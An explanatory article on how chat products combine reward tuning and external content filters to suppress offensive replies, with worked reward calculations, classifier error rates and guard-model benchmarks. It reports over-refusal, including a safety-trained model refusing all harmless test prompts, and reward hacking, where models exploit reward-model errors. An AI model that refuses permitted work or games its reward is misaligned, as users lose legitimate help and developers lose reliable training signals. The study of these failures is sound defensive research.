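# Content filters as a backstop for chat models trained not to produce offensive text

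## What reward tuning and content filters each do in a chat product

A chat model is a program that continues text, set up so that the continuation reads as a reply to the user's message. Companies that offer chat models to the public have two main ways of keeping hate, harassment and similar material out of the replies. They can train the model with rewards, giving higher scores to the replies they want and lower scores to the ones they don't, which produces the *tuned model*. They can also run a *filter*, a separate classifier that checks the user's message or the model's reply and can block it. Many products use both, with the filter meant to catch the *residual*, the offensive replies that the tuned model still occasionally writes.

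### One message from start to finish

Suppose a user types a question into a customer-service bot. The product places the message after a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is usually hidden from the user. An input filter checks the user's message. If the message passes, the tuned model generates a reply and an output filter checks it. The product displays the reply if it passes too.

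Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* documents this arrangement for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. Classifiers check both the prompt and the reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and assign one of four severity levels (safe, low, medium or high). When the filter stops a prompt, the developer's application receives an error. When it stops a reply, the application normally receives no text, only a code giving the content filter as the reason. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message inside the response. An application that doesn't check for that message relies on the tuned model alone during the outage.

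OpenAI's moderation guide describes a looser set-up, in which a developer can request scores for the input and output along with the reply. The model generates as usual, and the developer's code has to do any blocking. Anthropic runs several classifiers alongside conversations with its Claude models, and these can change how Claude responds mid-conversation. For agents, which are models that call outside tools such as a database, Microsoft offers two further checkpoints, one on the call to the tool and one on what the tool returns.

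### Why a model trained on internet text can be offensive

In the first stage of training, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. This objective doesn't distinguish between polite and vile text. If people on a forum tend to answer insults with insults, the network learns to predict an insult as the reply.

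*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes work at Facebook on a chatbot pretrained on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit. In one training example in the paper, someone says they hate everyone, and the reply is "I accept that I hate you too." A model trained on enough exchanges like this will produce similar ones.

Users can make offensive replies more likely by sending abusive messages. Xu and colleagues cite a study that found almost thirty times as much profanity when people talked to the chatbot Cleverbot as when they talked to another person, and earlier work suggesting that one in ten conversations with a bot may contain unprovoked abuse. Their own models frequently copied the input, and chatbots of that generation tended to agree with the user, so a model given a slur could repeat or endorse it.

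Removing offensive text from the training data reduces the toxic text that a model produces unprompted. But it leaves the model without examples of how to respond to hostile language, and the research that Xu and colleagues review found that models trained on cleaned data could still produce toxic text when given the right prompt.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to change these tendencies after pretraining is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) outlines the version that OpenAI used in production. The developer first trains the model on example conversations with good replies. People then rank different replies to the same prompt. The developer uses these rankings to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number.

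The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Fitting the formula to the human choices therefore raises the scores of preferred replies and lowers those of rejected ones.

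In the last stage, the chat model writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Developers normally include a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without it, the chat model can produce poor text that still scores well, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

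Reward tuning depends heavily on the quality of the comparisons. When the instructions are vague, annotators fall back on their own views, and the model can become overcautious or judgmental. In one experiment that Mu and colleagues describe, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no help to a user in another country. Self-harm differs from offensive text, but vague instructions can cause the same problem with both.

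### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

Developers who want fewer offensive replies often change the reward in that last stage. This is commonly called reward shaping, an unfortunate name because the term already had a stricter meaning.

In the strict sense, shaping means adding small rewards during a long task to help an agent learn, because an agent rewarded only at the end learns slowly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the standard cautionary case, a bicycle-riding agent from 1998. Its designers rewarded progress towards a goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly.

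Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount on each later step. Over a whole run almost all of these terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which removes the Φ(s₁) term, and so on down the line. What survives is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, and a last term that disappears if the final state has potential zero. Every course of action from a given start has gained or lost the same amount, so whichever was best before is still best. Circling no longer pays, since (leaving the discount aside) riding away from the goal costs exactly what riding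 back earns. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains the converse: an added reward of any other form may change which behaviour is best, unless one assumes more about the task.

For removing offensive text, shaping in this sense is useless. If the reward model gives its top score to a joke with a slur in it, a potential-based term moves the total for every reply to that prompt by the same amount, and the joke still wins. The developer wants a different winner. So Mu and colleagues add a second score to the reward model's, computed from rules about what the reply should and should not contain. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which multiplies two scores:

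reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply that clearly breaks the rules has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal that explains itself and offers an alternative can still get a substantial reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) also applies the term to transforming the reward model's score so that it rises quickly at first and then levels off. This is meant to stop the chat model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

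Bahrpeyma classes RLHF as reward *replacement*. Strict shaping assumes a known, correct reward that the added term must not change. In RLHF nobody has such a reward, and the reward model approximates preferences that people have expressed only through comparisons. The 1999 guarantee therefore does not apply to shaping in the loose sense. A penalty intended to suppress slurs may also make the model decline a history question about them. No theorem rules out this kind of *over-refusal*, so the developer has to measure it.

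### Scores, thresholds and errors

A filter scores a piece of text without changing the chat model. OpenAI's moderation model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, with higher scores meaning more confidence that the text belongs in that category. It also returns a yes-or-no verdict. Turning a score into a verdict requires a *threshold*, the score above which the system acts.

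In *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 4*, the data scientist Anderson submitted a question to an earlier version of that service about how to poison someone slowly without their noticing. The question is a request for criminal advice, not offensive text, but the mechanics are the same. The service returned a violence score of 0.58 and a verdict of "false", so OpenAI's threshold for violence was evidently higher than 0.58. A developer who found that too lax could ignore the verdict and act on any score above 0.5.

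Wherever the threshold sits, some errors remain. The following figures are invented, for 10,000 replies from a tuned model:

| | Filter flags the reply | Filter passes the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive reply | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless reply | 60 | 9,890 | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 60 harmless replies that the filter flags are *false positives*. *Recall* is the share of offensive replies that the filter catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Most of its flags are wrong even though it flags only about 0.6% of harmless replies, because harmless replies outnumber offensive ones by about two hundred to one. With a lower threshold, the filter would catch some of the 10 offensive replies it missed but would also flag more harmless ones.

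Some false positives are refusals that the model was tuned to give. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. A reply that declines to write a racist joke and explains what is wrong with it contains much of the vocabulary that a filter is designed to detect.

In the first row of the table, training determines how many offensive replies the model produces, which is 50. Training changes which replies are likely in every conversation, but it rarely makes a reply impossible, since the model still draws each word from a range of candidates with different probabilities. The filter doesn't change how many offensive replies the model produces. It checks replies one at a time and stops 40 of the 50, so 10 reach users.

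Training can teach the model to give a better answer instead of an offensive one, whereas a filter that blocks a reply leaves the user with an error or a stock phrase. The filter is much easier to change, though. Anderson points out that a developer can adjust the filter's threshold or swap in another classifier without retraining the chat model or even having access to its internals.

### What counts as offensive

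Offensive text covers hate, harassment, sexual content, violent content and abuse, but OpenAI and Microsoft categorize it differently. OpenAI reserves "hate" for content based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability, so hateful remarks about chess players count as harassment. Its sexual category excludes sex education. Microsoft puts harassment and bullying under hate, and also lists bullying under violence, along with weapons and stalking. Both companies' filters also check for self-harm, and OpenAI's check for advice on committing crimes. These are separate problems from offensive text, but they can show how filters behave.

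People disagree about what is offensive, so a filter with 80% recall catches 80% of the replies that a particular set of people labelled offensive. Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies and asked them to guess how much of the population would consider each one unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half. That seems sensible, since there is no single answer. The same paper cites an analysis that traced many toxicity-classifier errors to inconsistent labels, and another that found markers of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Anderson makes the related complaint that filters tend to over-flag speech about marginalised groups.

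Companies respond by writing down their definitions. Mu and colleagues distinguish a *content policy*, which defines the disallowed content by category, from a *behaviour policy*, which sets out how the model should answer each category of request. Having both helps when, for example, a user pastes in a hateful post and asks whether it is hate speech. The post meets the content policy's definition of hate, but the model should still answer.

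### A safety layer, or safety inside the model

The choice between filtering and training dates from when chatbots were far weaker than they are today. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2020 and called the filter a "safety layer". A classifier checks the user's message and the bot's reply, and if either fails, the bot gives a stock response or changes the subject to one of 1,087 topics judged safe.

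Their alternative was "baked-in" safety. They ran a classifier over the training data and substituted a safe reply wherever it flagged either the latest message or the reply the model was supposed to learn. In one example, the original reply to a crude remark about someone's looks was another insult, and the edited reply was an invitation to talk about paddleboarding. They then trained the model on the edited data, and it needed no classifier once deployed.

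Any improvement to a separate classifier benefits whichever model it is used with. But a separate classifier takes extra computing power, and anyone who downloads a publicly released model can leave the classifier out. Xu and colleagues thought that in the long term safety should be built into the model itself.

Developers can add a safety layer, build safety into the model, or do both, but the two choices are not independent. The baked-in chatbot learned to be cautious from a classifier's labels, and Mu and colleagues used an automated moderation model to find prompts for safety training. A developer who uses the same classifier to prepare the training data and to screen the finished product risks having both layers miss the same offensive text.

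## Writing the rules and shaping the reward

Before a company can penalise offensive replies, it has to decide which replies count as offensive (the content policy) and what the model should write instead (the behaviour policy). Mu and colleagues assume that a company has already agreed both policies with everyone concerned. Their paper includes a simplified example of each but doesn't cover how to draft them.

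### How the policies treat hate speech

The example covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and uses three kinds of response. *Comply* means answering as helpfully as possible. A *hard refusal* contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A *soft refusal* declines more gently, in words suited to the user's situation.

Under Mu and colleagues' policy, the model either complies with a hate speech request or gives a hard refusal. They reserve soft refusals for self-harm, where a user in despair needs more than a curt apology. The table applies the policy to some typical requests, the last of which is in their words.

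| Request | Content category | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A pasted post, with the question whether it is hate speech | Classification | Comply |
| When a certain slur entered American English | Historical context | Comply |
| A summary of a historical persecution | Summary of events | Comply |
| A joke that demeans an ethnic group | Hateful content | Hard refusal |
| "How do I exterminate all Americans" | Hateful content | Hard refusal |

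The first three rows are boundary cases because the requests contain or discuss hateful material, but the user isn't asking the model to produce more of it. If the content policy had a single category called "hate speech", all five requests would fall into it, and the model would learn to refuse a moderator who wants help classifying a slur. A usable policy therefore needs categories for acceptable requests that resemble unacceptable ones.

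Some requests still don't fit the rules well. A novelist who wants dialogue for a racist character is asking for new hateful text, but in a context that many people would accept. The model has only two responses available, so it must write the whole speech or nothing. In the erotic category, the example policy refuses illegal sexual content and allows classification, translation and education, but it doesn't list ordinary erotic fiction as either refused or allowed.

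Different labelers can apply the same written policy differently. Mu and colleagues compared human and automatic labels for how the model should respond to each training prompt. People agreed with 90% of the automatic "hard refusal" labels and 85% of the automatic "comply" labels. Each wrong label trains the model towards the wrong kind of reply.

### Rule-based rewards, step by step

In 2024 Mu and colleagues published rule-based rewards, a method for turning such policies into a training reward. OpenAI has since moved on to other methods, but this one is still a useful example because the paper documents every step.

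The starting point is a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests among them, so it hasn't learned to favour refusals. On prompts that called for a hard refusal, its scores didn't separate perfect refusals from clumsy ones, or either from replies with disallowed content.

The researchers then broke the policies down into 21 *propositions*, yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as whether it contains a short apology, criticises the user's values, or contains disallowed content. They did this because language models are more accurate on small questions like these than when rating a reply against a long policy.

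A second language model, the *grader*, answers the questions. It receives the user's prompt, the reply, a description of the policy and one proposition, and is told to answer only yes or no. The probability it gives to "yes" is called a feature. The researchers adjusted the wording of the questions by hand until the grader's answers matched their own labels on 518 replies. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 94% of propositions correctly, while the smallest judged 44% correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

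*Ranking rules* define which combinations of propositions are good. When a request calls for a hard refusal, an ideal reply contains only an apology and a statement of inability. Judgmental, threatening or insulting language makes a refusal unacceptable, and disallowed content puts a reply in the lowest class. The grader's answers also yield a probability for each of five such classes, and these probabilities are added as features, for a total of 20 for hard refusals.

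The total reward adds a weighted sum of the features to the reward model's score:

R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here R_rm is the reward model's score, each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply with the disallowed content. The rules put the four in order, and a fitting procedure looked for weights that reproduce that order. For every pair in which one reply should beat another, it computes a *hinge loss*:

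loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse reply) − R_total(better reply))

The loss is zero when the better reply outscores the worse one by at least 1, and it grows as that margin shrinks or turns negative. The procedure minimises the average loss over all pairs. Because there are so few weights, this takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. When the policy changes, the developer can rewrite the rules and refit the weights without collecting new human rankings, but the chat model still has to be retrained with reinforcement learning.

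### Three replies to a request for a bigoted joke

Suppose a user asks for a joke demeaning an ethnic group. The model could write the joke, refuse with a lecture on the user's morals, or refuse plainly. This example uses only three features, with invented weights: disallowed content (−5), judgmental language (−2) and a clear statement of inability (+1).

| | Joke | Scolding refusal | Plain refusal |
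|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Probability of disallowed content | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Probability of judgmental language | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Probability of a statement of inability | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Weighted sum of features | −4.88 | −1.10 | +0.87 |
| Total reward | −1.88 | 0.40 | 1.87 |

Ranked by helpfulness alone, the joke comes first because it is what the user asked for, and the scolding refusal comes second because it has some content, unlike the plain refusal. The added terms reverse this order. The plain refusal then scores 1.47 higher than the scolding one, and both score more than 2 higher than the joke, so the hinge loss is zero for every pair.

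If the weight on judgmental language were −1 instead of −2, the scolding refusal would total 1.35 and the plain one 1.90. The plain refusal would still rank higher, but its lead of 0.55 would be less than the required margin of 1, leaving a loss of 0.45. The fitting procedure would therefore keep lowering the weight. Without the margin, it could stop at a tiny lead, and the reward would do little to train the chat model toward the plain refusal.

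### What the method achieved

Mu and colleagues compared three models. One had only helpfulness training. Another also learned from human safety data, with annotators who knew the policies rating four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7. The remaining model used rule-based rewards. Members of the research team then judged replies without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Replies without disallowed content ("not-unsafe") | Harmless requests answered ("not-over-refusing") |
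|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.70% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% |

The human data produced the safest model, but that model refused about one harmless request in seven. In one example, it declined to explain how to steal a base in baseball. Everyday use would produce fewer such refusals, because many of the harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording. The model may also be less safe than its perfect safety score suggests. The evaluators had 353 prompts, only 70 of which called for a refusal, and a sample of that size can't rule out a failure rate somewhat under 1%.

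A larger automated test used 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The grader found disallowed content in about 31% of the replies from the helpfulness-only model, 4% from the rule-based model and 0.2% from the model with human safety data. With two other classifiers, the rule-based model's figure was between 4% and 5%. The researchers selected the prompts with their own moderation model, so the test leaves out unsafe requests that this model misses.

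Which model is better depends partly on whether the product also has an external filter. A filter can stop some of the offensive replies that the rule-based model still writes, but it can't restore an answer that the tuned model has declined to give.

The 84.70% figure also comes from a second attempt. After the first training run on human data, the model refused every harmless prompt in the test set, which gave it a perfect safety score. The researchers had asked annotators for varied replies but hadn't specified how many harmless prompts should come with an example of a bad refusal, and only a third did. Across all the data, highly rated refusals outnumbered low-rated ones three to one, and the reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as high as a helpful answer.

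The safety data made up only 1% of that reward model's training data, but it still ruined the chat model. The researchers fixed the data by replacing one weaker reply to every harmless prompt with a stock refusal from a list of about 50, then trained again. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because they penalise needless refusals directly during training.

### Why some offensive replies remain

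Even a perfect reward would leave some offensive replies, because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With that penalty, the usual objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to a reply y, and π(y) is the tuned model's probability for the same reply. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the tuned model's replies, and β sets the price of drifting. At the optimum, the quantity r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be equal for all replies, where r(y) is the reward. If it were higher for one reply than for another, shifting a little probability towards that reply would improve the total. Solving for π gives

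π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The exponential is never zero, so any reply the model could give before training remains possible afterward. Training makes a low-reward reply rarer by a factor that depends on how far its reward falls below those of other replies.

Suppose the starting model answers a certain kind of prompt offensively 2% of the time, and those replies score 5 points lower than the alternatives, with β = 1. Their relative weight is then multiplied by exp(−5), or about 0.0067. The share of offensive replies falls to 0.02 × 0.0067 / (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.0067), about 0.014%. This is more than a hundredfold reduction, but 10 million replies to such prompts would still include roughly 1,400 offensive ones.

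The calculation assumes a grader that recognises every offensive reply. Suppose instead that it misses one in a hundred and scores those as highly as harmless replies. Training then does nothing to make them rarer. The table gives the number of offensive replies per 10 million for different reward gaps:

| Reward gap | Grader recognises all | Grader misses 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
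| 5 | 1,400 | 3,400 |
| 10 | 9 | 2,050 |

Raising the gap from 5 to 10 eliminates almost all the replies that the grader recognises but does not affect the other 2,000 or so. Past a certain point, a developer gains more from a better grader than from a bigger penalty. Real graders are worse than the one in this example. The largest that Mu and colleagues tested was right about disallowed content 97% of the time. If the deployed filter were also used as the grader, both layers would miss the same offensive text.

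Training also stops short of the theoretical optimum. The chat model learns from the replies it writes during training, and the main experiments of Mu and colleagues used fewer than 7,000 safety prompts, each only once. A failure that occurs once in several thousand replies may hardly ever appear in such a run, so the reward has little chance to suppress it.

Users also send prompts unlike any in the training set, such as slurs in a dialect that the annotators didn't know or an insult built up over several messages. The model's behaviour on these prompts depends on how well its training generalises. The formula describes only prompts for which training computed a reward, so it doesn't help here.

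### The price of a larger penalty

A developer who finds the residual too high can increase the weights, but this also lowers the scores of good replies that the grader is unsure about. For example, a good answer to the question about when a slur entered American English quotes the slur, and the grader might give it a 0.2 probability of disallowed content. Suppose the reward model scores the answer at 3 and a refusal at 1. A weight of −5 reduces the answer's score to 2, which is still higher than the refusal's. A weight of −50 reduces it to −7, so the refusal scores higher unless another rule penalises refusing.

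Mu and colleagues tried something close to this on a medium-sized model. They replaced the fitted weights with hand-set ones, running from +1 for an ideal reply to −1 for disallowed content, and multiplied them by ten. The share of replies free of disallowed content rose from 96.2% to 98.6%, while the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 90.3% to 87.7%. The loss of 2.6 points is only slightly larger than its statistical error, so this experiment is weak evidence on its own. The trade-off was clearer when the researchers varied the mix of training prompts. With a higher proportion of requests to refuse, the model became safer but refused more harmless requests.

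A better grader reduces the conflict between safety and over-refusal. When Mu and colleagues used larger graders, over-refusals fell and safety stayed about the same. With small graders, the chat model mostly learned to refuse, which is a fairly reliable way to score well when the reward can't distinguish a bad request from a harmless one.

### Training on the written policy

In ordinary RLHF, the chat model is trained without the policy text. Annotators or graders apply the policy, and the model has to infer the rules from their scores. Rule-based rewards have the same limitation, since only the grader receives the policy text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

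The developer starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each training conversation, the developer puts the relevant part of the policy into the system prompt, and the model reasons about it and answers. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt but keeps the reasoning and the answer, and trains the model to reproduce both. To do this well, the model has to learn what the policy says and how to apply it. Next, the developer trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the policy.

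For hate speech, training a model to reason about the policy could help most with boundary cases, such as a request to classify text that contains a slur. A model that has learned only from scores may associate the slur with refusal, while one that reasons about the policy can work out that the user wants a classification and that the policy allows it. OpenAI reported that o1, its first model of this kind, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing malicious prompts and at answering harmless ones. Those tests mostly concerned other harms, and the models differed in more than their safety training, so the result is only weak evidence that the method helps with offensive text.

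Safety training does not eliminate unsafe replies. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on safety reasoning written by larger ones, covering hate speech, harassment, sexual content and other harms. They drew eight replies to each harmful test prompt. In a large share of the cases where a model had failed on a single try, more than half of its eight replies were safe, so whether a user received an unsafe reply depended partly on chance.

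The researchers also compared the model's word probabilities before and after safety training, and found that the unsafe replies were closer to what the earlier version would have written. This fits the exponential formula, in which the probability after training is still a multiple of the starting probability. Pathmanathan and Huang used this pattern to pick, from the eight replies, the one whose internal representation least resembled the earlier model's. On three sets of harmful requests, this cut the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average. It also lowered scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by about 8% and 11%, and generating eight replies takes far more computation than generating one.

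One weakness is that the same classifier, Llama Guard, filtered the training data and judged the final replies, so any harmful reply it fails to recognise counts as safe at both stages. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones. Still, the study gives direct evidence that a model can learn to reason about a safety policy and sometimes write the disallowed reply anyway.

### Safe completions

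The reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety builds on this kind of training. Yuan and colleagues designed it to address a weakness of refusal training. Because refusal training teaches the model to judge the request, the model can answer one request for dangerous information and refuse another for the same information that sounds more malicious. *Safe completions* shift the judgment from the request to the reply.

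The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving a limited answer that stays within the policy, and refusing with a short reason and a constructive alternative. The limited answer covers cases like the novelist's, which the 2024 policy did not provide for. For example, the model might write a scene that makes the character's prejudice plain without a page of slurs. The tuned model writes such answers itself, whereas some products use an external component to rewrite replies afterwards.

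The safety score has intermediate values for mild or borderline violations. Some invented scores for the bigoted-joke request show the effect:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigoted joke | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly demeaning joke | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Plain refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Refusal that offers a joke on another theme | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

Rule-based rewards add the helpfulness score and the penalty together, so a very helpful reply could in principle outweigh its penalty. Multiplying them prevents this, but a mildly demeaning joke can still score higher than a plain refusal. Multiplication works well when the model can find a reply that is both safe and useful, but it is less reassuring when the only safe reply is unhelpful.

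It doesn't eliminate the residual either. Rewards between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so if the developer also penalises drift, how much training suppresses offensive replies depends heavily on β. With β = 1, even the largest possible gap makes an offensive reply only about 2.7 times rarer relative to the alternatives. With β = 0.2, the same gap has as much effect as the 5-point gap in the earlier calculation.

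To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, covering hate speech, erotic content, crime and private data. On malicious prompts about hate, the safe-completion version wrote safe replies more often than the refusal-trained one. Across all malicious prompts, its safe replies also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. GPT-5 did better than the older o3 on malicious hate and erotic prompts, though the two differ in many other ways.

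Yuan and colleagues found that when the safe-completion models failed, the content tended to be less harmful. This result covers all the prompts together, most of which concerned crime, and human reviewers checked the automated grading only for that topic. If the pattern holds for offensive text, failures would do less damage but might be harder for a filter to catch, because they would look more like acceptable replies.

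Others have taken the same general approach as OpenAI. Yuan and colleagues point out that Anthropic reported favouring replies that were both within policy and more helpful when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method keeps the refusal but steers the model during generation towards explaining the refusal and offering something constructive.

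### What recent system cards report on hate and harassment

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release. OpenAI's cards are useful here because the company tests for disallowed content without external safeguards, so the scores reflect the tuned model alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card from August, reports the share of replies free of disallowed content on a deliberately difficult set of conversations. For hate, the two new ChatGPT models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 0.982 and 0.965. The model they replaced had scored 0.965, and three earlier models had scored 1.000. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new models and their immediate predecessor. That may well be because the test is very small, since zero, one and two failures in 57 conversations would give scores of 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965.

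A score of 0.982 doesn't mean that 1.8% of ChatGPT's replies are hateful, or even 1.8% of its replies to hateful users. OpenAI built the set from cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

The August table has no separate row for harassment, but the 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, a version that can carry out tasks on the web, does. OpenAI reported that the agent scored 0.803 for threatening harassment, up from 0.672 for o3, but still failed on about one prompt in five. It scored 0.926 for non-violent hate, up from 0.840. On an easier standard test, it scored a perfect 1.000 for a combined category that OpenAI defines as including threatening harassment, hate and extremist propaganda. The tuned model's measured failure rate therefore depends on which prompts the tester picks.

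OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) renames the measure "safe completion rate". OpenAI found that Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across these tests, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. On prompts that combine images and text, Astra's score for hate was slightly lower than Sol's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

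OpenAI had more trouble with sexual content and gore than with hate. In the August tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than its predecessor on both sexual content (0.914, down from 0.970) and gore (0.765, down from 0.827). OpenAI treated both as real declines but released the model anyway. For sexual content, it relied on an additional safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic text from reaching users.

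## Choosing and building the filter

An external safeguard, like the one OpenAI relied on for erotic text, can be anything from a list of banned words to a second language model that reasons about a written policy. More elaborate filters handle context better, but they add delay and use more computing power for every message they check. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit this by using a simpler filter to select which messages a more elaborate one checks.

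### Word lists

The simplest filter blocks any message that contains a word from a banned list. It needs no training data and almost no computing power, and the developer can see which word caused each block.

A keyword filter misses "People like you should never have been born", which contains no word that anyone would ban, but blocks a good answer about the history of a slur because the answer includes the slur. Filters that match parts of words also make mistakes like the well-known one of blocking the name of the English town of Scunthorpe, which contains an obscenity. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the safety-tools organisation ROOST, keyword rules handle clear-cut cases well but can struggle with satire, coded language and fine policy distinctions.

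A short list of blocked words can still be useful. A homework helper for children has little reason to print certain slurs in any context, and a list will stop them if the spelling matches. But reward tuning has probably already removed most of the crude replies that a list would catch, so a list will catch few of the offensive replies that remain.

### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

To build a trained classifier, a developer collects thousands of texts, pays people to label them under the content policy, and trains a model to predict the labels. OpenAI's moderation service works this way. Todor Markov and colleagues at the company described an early version in 2022 and released a labelled test set that researchers still use.

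OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier trained on labelled texts infers the rules from what the unsafe ones have in common, without ever receiving the policy itself. Such classifiers are fast and need little compute to run, but they have to be retrained when the policy changes, usually with new labels. They can also learn the wrong rule. If most of the training examples that contain the word "gay" are abusive, the classifier may treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

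Most hate-speech classifiers learned from posts written by people, and a chat product needs one that works on text written by a model. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, tested nine classifiers on such text. Their main measure was the *F1 score*, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when both are high. The filter in the invented example earlier, with 40% precision and 80% recall, would score 0.53.

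OpenAI's omni-moderation model scored 0.94 on text from GPT-3.5 but only 0.66 on text from GPT-4. Part of that drop occurred because about 72% of the GPT-3.5 samples were hateful, against 30% of the GPT-4 samples. A filter that flagged everything would score 0.84 on the GPT-3.5 samples and 0.46 on the GPT-4 samples. On posts written by people, omni-moderation scored 0.52. The ranking of classifiers also changed with the source, and TweetHate did best on both the GPT-4 text and the human posts. A published score is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will work on a particular product's replies, and a developer needs to label a sample of those replies to find out.

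### Language models fine-tuned as guards

In 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to judge conversations. It takes the user's message, and the reply if there is one, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", along with the category of any violation. Later guard models include Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

A guard starts as a general language model that can already recognize idioms and insults, so it can learn the task from relatively few examples. *TRACE* (2026) lists about 14,000 training examples for the original Llama Guard and 10,500 for ShieldGemma. Later developers used far more, about 87,000 for WildGuard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 guard that also explains its verdicts.

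The guards differ in what they return. ShieldGemma gives a probability that the text violates a policy, so the developer can choose a threshold. WildGuard gives yes-or-no labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal, but it doesn't name a category of harm. The refusal label can help a product avoid blocking refusals by mistake. Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", for text that some policies would allow. The tests in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) used a threshold of 0.5 for calling a prompt unsafe and 0.8 for a reply.

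Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, compared several of these guards with their own much smaller model. The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, on five sets of prompts and four sets of replies. The last column gives scores on the reply set based on XSTest's alarmingly worded questions.

| Guard | Parameters | Prompts | Replies | XSTest replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
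| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 | 74.3 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 | 88.9 |
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 89.4 | 69.3 | 63.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 | 83.0 |

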